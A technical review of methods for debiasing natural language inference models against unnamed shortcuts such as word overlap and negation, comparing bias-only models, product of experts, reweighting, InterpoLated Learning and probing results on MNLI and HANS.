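The bias-only model probably learned more than length. At each of four model sizes, its accuracy at predicting people's preferences was within one point of the main model's. At the largest size, it scored 66.7% and the main model 67.5%. A model that compared only lengths would probably have done much worse, so the noise must have left much other information intact. Some of that information may have been about the quality of the answers, in which case training would have done less to teach the main model about quality. Using only word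 counts would have represented the shortcut more precisely. He, Zha and Wang had already used such a length feature for NLI, though only in combination with overlap and negation. It was the difference between the two sentences' word counts divided by the sum of those counts.

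## When nobody names the shortcut, and what debiasing leaves behind

A developer who builds a bias-only model from overlap features must already know that overlap is a problem. Several methods don't require knowing the shortcut in advance. Their bias-only model reads the whole text, but the developer limits what it can learn, hoping it will learn little besides shortcuts. The developer then trains the main model against it with product of experts or a related method.

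### Making a weak model on purpose

*Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases* trains its bias-only model, a second copy of BERT, on only 2,000 random MNLI pairs for three passes. The idea came from a test in which the researchers added a number to the hypothesis in 30% of MNLI pairs, and this number usually matched the label. Early in training, BERT scored 100% on test pairs where the number matched the label and almost 0% where it didn't, so it had learned to use the number before it learned much else.

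The amount of training matters because the bias-only model has to be confident. After one pass through 5,000 pairs, it gave most of its predictions a probability of only about 0.4, close to the 0.33 expected from guessing. Multiplying by such even probabilities hardly changes the main model's training. Three passes through 2,000 pairs produced a confident model.

Sanh, Wolf and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from others' mistakes*, limit the model's size instead. They train TinyBERT, which has 4 million parameters compared with BERT's 110 million, on all of MNLI. It reaches 67% accuracy there, against 84% for BERT.

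Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Bias Mitigation through Bias Experts in Natural Language Understanding*, see a fault in using an ordinary three-label classifier for this purpose. Its probabilities must add up to 1, so a pair can get a high probability of "neutral" merely because it has neither the overlap that suggests entailment nor the negation that suggests contradiction. Training would then discount the pair as if a shortcut had solved it. They therefore train three more small models, called bias experts, each of which only decides whether a pair has one particular label. If q is the probability that TinyBERT gives to a pair's correct label, the pair's weight in training an expert is

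q^α if the correct label is the expert's own, and (1 − q)^α otherwise

With α at 0.2, an entailment pair that is easy for TinyBERT (q = 0.9) has a weight of 0.98 for the entailment expert, and one that TinyBERT gets wrong (q = 0.1) has a weight of 0.63. The two weights are reversed for pairs with other labels, so each expert concentrates on the shortcuts for its own label. Their combined outputs serve as the bias-only model in a product of experts.

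*End-to-End Self-Debiasing Framework for Robust NLU Training* (2021) trains the bias-only model and the main model together, without a separate first stage. Each model adjusts the weights of the other's examples.

### Accuracy without a named shortcut

The table gives BERT's accuracy in percent. "Fading" means shrinking the bias-only model's influence during training by raising its probabilities to a power that falls from 1 to 0.8, then rescaling them.

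| Bias-only model | Training of the main model | MNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | ordinary | 84.5 | 61.5–62.4 |
| BERT, 2,000 examples | product of experts | 80.7 | 68.5 |
| BERT, 2,000 examples | product of experts, fading | 81.9 | 66.8 |
| BERT, 2,000 examples | reweighting, fading | 82.3 | 69.7 |
| BERT, 2,000 examples | confidence regularization | 83.9 | 67.7 |
| TinyBERT | product of experts | 81.4 | 68.8 |
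| TinyBERT | product of experts plus ordinary loss | 83.3 | 67.9 |
| Trained together with the main model | reweighting | 83.2 | 71.2 |
| One expert per label | product of experts plus ordinary loss | 82.7 | 72.6 |

Bias-only models built from overlap features had brought BERT to between 67.9% and 69.2% with the same three training methods. Leaving the shortcut unnamed therefore reduces accuracy on HANS little or not at all. It often reduces accuracy more on MNLI, probably because a model given the whole text can solve more pairs, so the main model learns less from them.

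Most of these figures are averages over five runs with no measure of spread. Sanh and colleagues report large standard deviations over six runs. With the product alone, accuracy on the non-entailment pairs of HANS rose from 26.7% (± 6.2) to 56.4% (± 5.9), while accuracy on the entailment pairs fell from 98.1% (± 0.6) to 81.1% (± 8.1). In the overlap group, average accuracy over both labels fell from about 76% to 73%, so the product only moved errors from one label to the other in that group. Clark and colleagues' product had the same effect.

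Adding the ordinary loss preserved accuracy on the entailment pairs but left accuracy on false overlap hypotheses at 66.0%, with a standard deviation of 20.2 points. Jeon and colleagues report 83.7% on the same false hypotheses and present this as a clear improvement, but the 17.7-point difference is smaller than the older result's standard deviation, and they give no spread for their own result.

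A method for unknown shortcuts should not need a test set for a known shortcut to choose its settings. *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases* meets this standard by choosing the number of examples and passes from the training data alone. The target is a bias-only model that is 60% to 70% accurate on unseen pairs and assigns a probability above 0.9 to more than 90% of its predictions. Sanh and colleagues plot accuracy on MNLI and HANS for several model sizes and loss weights, but give no rule for choosing among them without HANS. The bias experts use an α of 0.2, the value at which HANS accuracy peaks, although MNLI accuracy also starts to fall beyond it. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that tuning is a problem for such methods and leave tuning without information about the shortcut to future work.

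### Whether a weak model learns only shortcuts

All these methods assume that a weak model learns shortcuts before it learns the task. They also assume that the main model would use the same shortcuts on the same examples. Otherwise there would be no reason to discount those examples.

The first assumption has some support. Sanh and colleagues sorted 1,000 training pairs that TinyBERT got wrong with high confidence. In 43% of them, it predicted contradiction for a hypothesis with a negation word, and in another 43% it predicted entailment for a pair with at least five words in common. For example, it predicted that "Democrats concede that some safety net may be necessary" follows from the same sentence about conservatives.

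The models trained on 2,000 examples also behaved consistently. Nine of the ten scored 79% to 85% on the MNLI pairs that a simple overlap model gets right and 56% to 59% on the rest. The tenth learned nothing and guessed, which is easy to notice. Even 56% is well above the 33% expected from guessing, so the models must have used other shortcuts or some real knowledge of the task on those pairs. The training method discounts both in the same way.

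Sanh and colleagues tried a larger bias-only model, with 41.4 million parameters. The main model trained against it rejected 97% of the false hypotheses in HANS but accepted only 3% of the true ones, and it scored 28% on MNLI, worse than guessing. The bias-only model had gained so much real knowledge of the task that the main model was left to learn mainly from the bias-only model's mistakes.

Amirkhani and Pilehvar (2021), in *Don't Discard All the Biased Instances*, tested the second assumption. They took the MNLI validation pairs that both BERT and a bias-only model classified correctly, deleted one word at a time, and recorded how much each deletion lowered each model's score for the correct label. If the two lists of changes pointed in different directions, the models had relied on different words. To set the threshold for a difference, two people compared the lists for 1,000 examples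 from MNLI and FEVER, and their judgments closely matched the calculation.

With TinyBERT as the bias-only model, 62% of the validation pairs were easy in this sense, and BERT treated about a third of those, or a fifth of the whole set, differently. In one such pair, the bias-only model relied mostly on "never", while BERT also used "worked" in the premise and the phrase "never worked" in the hypothesis. Discounting such a pair discards an example that the main model was not solving by the shortcut. With a hypothesis-only model, BERT treated almost the same share of easy pairs differently, and the differences were most common when the label was entailment.

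These figures are only a rough guide to how much valid training data the methods waste. Amirkhani and Pilehvar point out that a main model using different words may be using a different shortcut. Conversely, BERT may have understood some of the pairs that count as "treated the same". As the example of the actor and the judge showed, deleting words one at a time can give the same scores for an overlap rule and for a model that understands who did what.

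The pairs that the bias-only model gets confidently wrong have the most influence on the main model. Some are the counterexamples that the method is meant to find, some are valid but difficult, and some are mislabeled. Sanh and colleagues compared their groups with an earlier map of training examples and found that the confident errors fell in its "hard-to-learn" region, where many examples are mislabeled. They see this as a strength, because the earlier work had found that hard-to-learn examples help models generalize. Nobody counted how many of the emphasized pairs were mislabeled.

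### A bias-only model that sees three words

A bias-only model can use only the information in its inputs, so one that is given a few isolated words should be unable to detect overlap, just as a person cannot express overlap by marking words. *DBR* appears to offer a test of this.

The method starts from an ordinary BERT classifier and uses integrated gradients to find the three words with the most influence on each prediction. A small network then tries to predict the label from those three words. The more confident it is, the more likely the method is to mask the words while training the main model, which minimizes

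L = L_label + λ JSD(p_original, p_masked)

The second term, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and is 0 if they are identical. It penalizes the main model for changing its prediction when the words are hidden.

Accuracy on HANS rose from 62.4% to 68.6%, while accuracy on MNLI stayed at 84.5%. The gain on HANS is about as large as the gain from bias-only models with overlap features, which suggests that the limits of the inputs may not have mattered. The result doesn't settle the question, because *DBR* does not report the spread between runs or separate scores for the two labels or the three heuristics.

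The network also seems to have received more information than the three words alone contain. After training on 2,000 examples, it predicted the labels of other pairs from the MNLI training set with 97.25% accuracy. TinyBERT, which reads both sentences in full, reaches 67% on MNLI's validation pairs. The network's inputs were BERT's encodings of the three words, which normally also reflect the surrounding text. If those encodings came from the classifier that had already trained on these pairs, they could have included information about the correct label.

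Masking may also weaken the overlap shortcut without detecting it. If the method hides "actor" in the premise but not in the hypothesis, the overlap is no longer complete, and the main model is penalized if its answer changes. A good model is penalized too, because it needs to know who acted.

Accuracy on HANS can rise even when the bias-only model cannot measure overlap, as He, Zha and Wang found with a hypothesis-only model. You therefore cannot tell from a higher score which shortcut the bias-only model captured. A clearer test would give the network encodings of isolated words and report results for each heuristic over several runs.

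### Mixing examples instead of discounting them

Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller (2025), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning*, keep every example at full weight and change its internal representation. TinyBERT first divides the training set into examples it gets right and examples it gets wrong. Whenever the main model trains on an example x that TinyBERT got right, the method picks a random example x′ that has the same label but that TinyBERT got wrong, and mixes the two:

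z = (1 − λ) h(x) + λ h(x′)

Here h is the main model's representation of an example, and λ is a random number between 0 and 0.5, so x always contributes at least half of z. The model then predicts the shared label from z. Suppose x is an entailment pair with complete overlap and x′ is one with little overlap. The mixture signals overlap more weakly than x but has the same label, so overlap becomes a less reliable clue.

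Korakakis and colleagues also ran several older methods themselves. The table shows BERT's accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation over five runs.

| Training | MNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.9 ± 0.3 | 62.4 ± 1.3 |
| Product of experts, known shortcut | 83.8 ± 0.7 | 69.7 ± 1.5 |
| Confidence regularization, known shortcut | 84.7 ± 0.6 | 71.9 ± 1.8 |
| Product of experts, TinyBERT | 83.8 ± 0.8 | 71.8 ± 1.3 |
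| InterpoLated Learning | 84.6 ± 0.5 | 75.6 ± 0.7 |

The improvement on HANS is well outside the spread, and it comes with almost no loss on MNLI. It also holds for larger models, with the 3-billion-parameter version of the language model T5 rising from 78.9% to 84.5%. But the HANS figures combine both labels, so they do not show whether the models accept fewer true hypotheses. Korakakis and colleagues also compared four ways of drawing λ by their accuracy on MNLI and HANS, so HANS may have influenced the choice.

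The method avoids the product but still relies on a weak model's errors to find counterexamples. One variant replaces TinyBERT's errors with the main model's own errors after two passes through the data, and its HANS score is almost the same, at 75.3%. This variant also assumes that models learn shortcuts first.

In another experiment, Korakakis and colleagues gave 5% of the training examples wrong labels. InterpoLated Learning then scored 64.8% on MNLI, compared with 41.8% for ordinary training and between 35% and 39% for four other correction methods. That order is consistent with the worry that emphasizing difficult examples also emphasizes mislabeled ones. But ordinary training lost 43 points, far more than one would expect from mislabeling 5% of the examples, so something else may have affected this experiment.

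### Reading the shortcut from inside the model

Higher accuracy on HANS shows that a model's answers depend less on overlap. It does not show that the model has stopped representing overlap internally. *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* examines this with probes. A probe is a small classifier that receives only a trained model's internal representation of a sentence pair and has to predict some property of the pair. The researchers trained linear probes for three properties:

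- whether every hypothesis word occurs in the premise
- whether the hypothesis is a subsequence of the premise
- whether the hypothesis contains one of 27 negative words

Half of the pairs for each probe had the property and half did not, so guessing would score 50%.

A probe's accuracy alone can mislead, because with enough training a probe may find even a faint trace of a property. The main measure therefore also takes into account how quickly the probe learns. Imagine sending the answers for n pairs to someone who already has the representations. Without a probe, each yes-or-no answer costs one bit. With a probe, an answer costs −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability that the probe gave it, and the probe keeps learning from the answers already sent. If the total cost is L bits, then

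compression = n / L

A compression of 1 means the representation did not help, and a higher value means the property is easier to extract. The table shows results for BERT on MNLI, averaged over five runs, together with accuracy on the matching non-entailment pairs in HANS. The reweighting in the last row raises the weights to a power, as Mahabadi and colleagues did.

| Training | Overlap: compression | Overlap: HANS (%) | Subsequence: compression | Subsequence: HANS (%) |
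|---|---|---|---|---|
| None on MNLI | 1.9 | – | 1.9 | – |
| Ordinary | 3.2 ± 0.2 | 38.9 ± 18.8 | 3.2 ± 0.3 | 6.5 ± 3.0 |
| Product, overlap features | 4.0 ± 0.5 | 65.3 ± 4.8 | 4.2 ± 0.5 | 17.4 ± 1.8 |
| Product, TinyBERT | 3.6 ± 0.3 | 63.5 ± 5.5 | 3.9 ± 0.5 | 13.2 ± 4.2 |
| Confidence regularization, few examples | 4.6 ± 0.5 | 53.2 ± 14.2 | 4.3 ± 0.4 | 18.4 ± 5.9 |
| Reweighting, TinyBERT | 4.8 ± 0.3 | 75.3 ± 4.8 | 4.6 ± 0.4 | 45.9 ± 6.9 |

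Ordinary fine-tuning makes overlap easier to extract, and every correction method makes it easier still. When the researchers strengthened the reweighting by raising the power from 1 to 4, compression also increased. They also tested nine general properties of sentences, such as tense and whether the subject is singular or plural, and found mostly small differences between ordinary and corrected models. The increase for overlap is therefore not just the result of corrected models representing everything more clearly.

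Compression is less consistently linked to accuracy than the paper's title suggests. Across seven combinations of dataset and property, the correlation between compression and improvement on the relevant test set ranged from −0.26 to 0.76, with only six to eight models behind each correlation. On SNLI, two of the corrected models improved on HANS although overlap became slightly harder to extract. On MNLI, negation became easier to extract even in some models that did not improve on difficult pairs. Korakakis and colleagues repeated the overlap test and again found higher compression for most older methods. InterpoLated Learning scored 2.7 (± 0.3) and ordinary training 2.9 (± 0.3), so the new method avoids the increase, but there is no clear evidence that it removes information about overlap.

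A probe can extract information that does not influence a model's answers. The probing researchers say that the increase is not necessarily bad. A good NLI model has to match words between the two sentences, so it may well represent how many of them match. The training method may even encourage this. A main model trained in a product with a bias-only model does best if it can predict when the bias-only model will be confident, and for the overlap shortcut this requires detecting overlap. Clark and colleagues found a similar effect with artificial tokens, where the main model learned to predict the bias-only model's errors.

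The finding still matters to someone who plans to train the model further. If overlap is easy to extract from a representation, a new last layer trained on ordinary NLI data could easily learn to use it again, though none of these studies tests whether this happens. A probe also doesn't show how much the model uses overlap now. Measuring that requires changing the overlap in a sentence pair and checking how the prediction changes.

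### Control and cost compared with human feedback

When a bias-only model is built from overlap features, the features show what the training was meant to remove. TinyBERT provides only a set of probabilities for each training pair. A person can read the pairs with the most extreme values. Sanh and colleagues did this with 1,000 pairs, but sorted them by two shortcuts that were already well known. They also noticed that words such as "dull" and "boring" in the hypothesis often came with a prediction of contradiction, and left this for later work. *DBR* can list the influential words most closely tied to each label. For contradiction these include "not", "no" and "never", but for entailment they include "the", "and" and "can", which are hard to interpret. *UNMASK* also discovers shortcuts automatically, without a list of known ones, and it produces predicates that people can read.

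Without descriptions of the patterns a method corrects for, people can't reject one and keep the rest. Someone reviewing *UNMASK*'s predicates for toxic comments could delete the one for insults before retraining. With a weak model, a developer can change its size, its training data or the strength of the correction, but each change affects every pattern at once.

This makes it hard to protect a legitimate cue. Negation is a shortcut when a model predicts contradiction for every hypothesis that contains "not", but "The actor did not sleep" does contradict "The actor slept". TinyBERT will probably get that pair right with high confidence, and the main model will then learn little from it. A developer could exempt such pairs by replacing the bias-only model's output with equal probabilities, which restores ordinary training for those examples. Someone would first have to describe the pairs,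 for example with a predicate, and none of the methods above includes this step.

The strength of debiasing also affects who is subject to more errors. Jeon and colleagues warn that their improvement on unusual examples comes with lower accuracy on typical ones, and that this could mean more errors for the majority group in toxicity classification or medical imaging.

An advantage of these methods is that they need no annotator. In Korakakis and colleagues' comparison, training against TinyBERT took six hours on MNLI instead of four, and nobody had to study the dataset first. The same procedure can be used on other tasks. Reweighting with bias-only models trained on 500 examples raised accuracy from 63.1% to 65.6% on a fact-checking test designed to defeat shortcuts. On PAWS, it raised the F1 score for non-duplicate pairs from 17.6% to 69.9% but lowered the score for duplicates from 48.7%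 to 43.7%.

Human feedback on a known shortcut can take little effort too. Sanh and colleagues' product of experts reached 74.6% (± 10.5) accuracy on the false overlap hypotheses in HANS but lost about three points on MNLI. Training with 1,215 pairs with swapped subjects and objects had already achieved nearly the same accuracy on HANS without that loss. But someone had to suspect the overlap shortcut before thinking of the swap.

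The strongest argument for automatic methods is that they can act on shortcuts that nobody has noticed. Tests such as HANS cannot show this, because they target known shortcuts. Accuracy on other datasets is better evidence, since these are unlikely to share all the accidental patterns of the training data. *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases* tested confidence regularization on four other NLI datasets. With a bias-only model trained on 2,000 examples, accuracy rose on all four, by 0.4 to 3.0 points. When the bias-only model used overlap features instead, accuracy rose on two and fell on two.

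Other results are less encouraging. Sanh and colleagues trained BERT on SNLI and tested it on seven other sets. The product of experts raised accuracy by more than four points on two of them, but lowered it by six on the GLUE diagnostic set and by three on SNLI's hard test pairs. Korakakis and colleagues found that training against TinyBERT raised average performance on unfamiliar data across six language tasks from 69.3% to only 69.5%, while InterpoLated Learning raised it to 72.4%.

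An automatic method can also find one shortcut and miss another. *Discover and Mitigate Unknown Biases with Debiasing Alternate Networks* (2022) tested this on images of digits with two color clues, one on the left and one on the right. When the left color was the stronger clue, an earlier automatic method, LfF, found only that one. When the two were equally strong, what LfF found depended on the random seed, and its accuracy varied between runs by as much as 34 points. The paper's method found both clues every time. The researchers could check this because they had planted the clues themselves. A developer working with real text has no list of the shortcuts it contains, and so can't tell from a higher score whether the method missed any.
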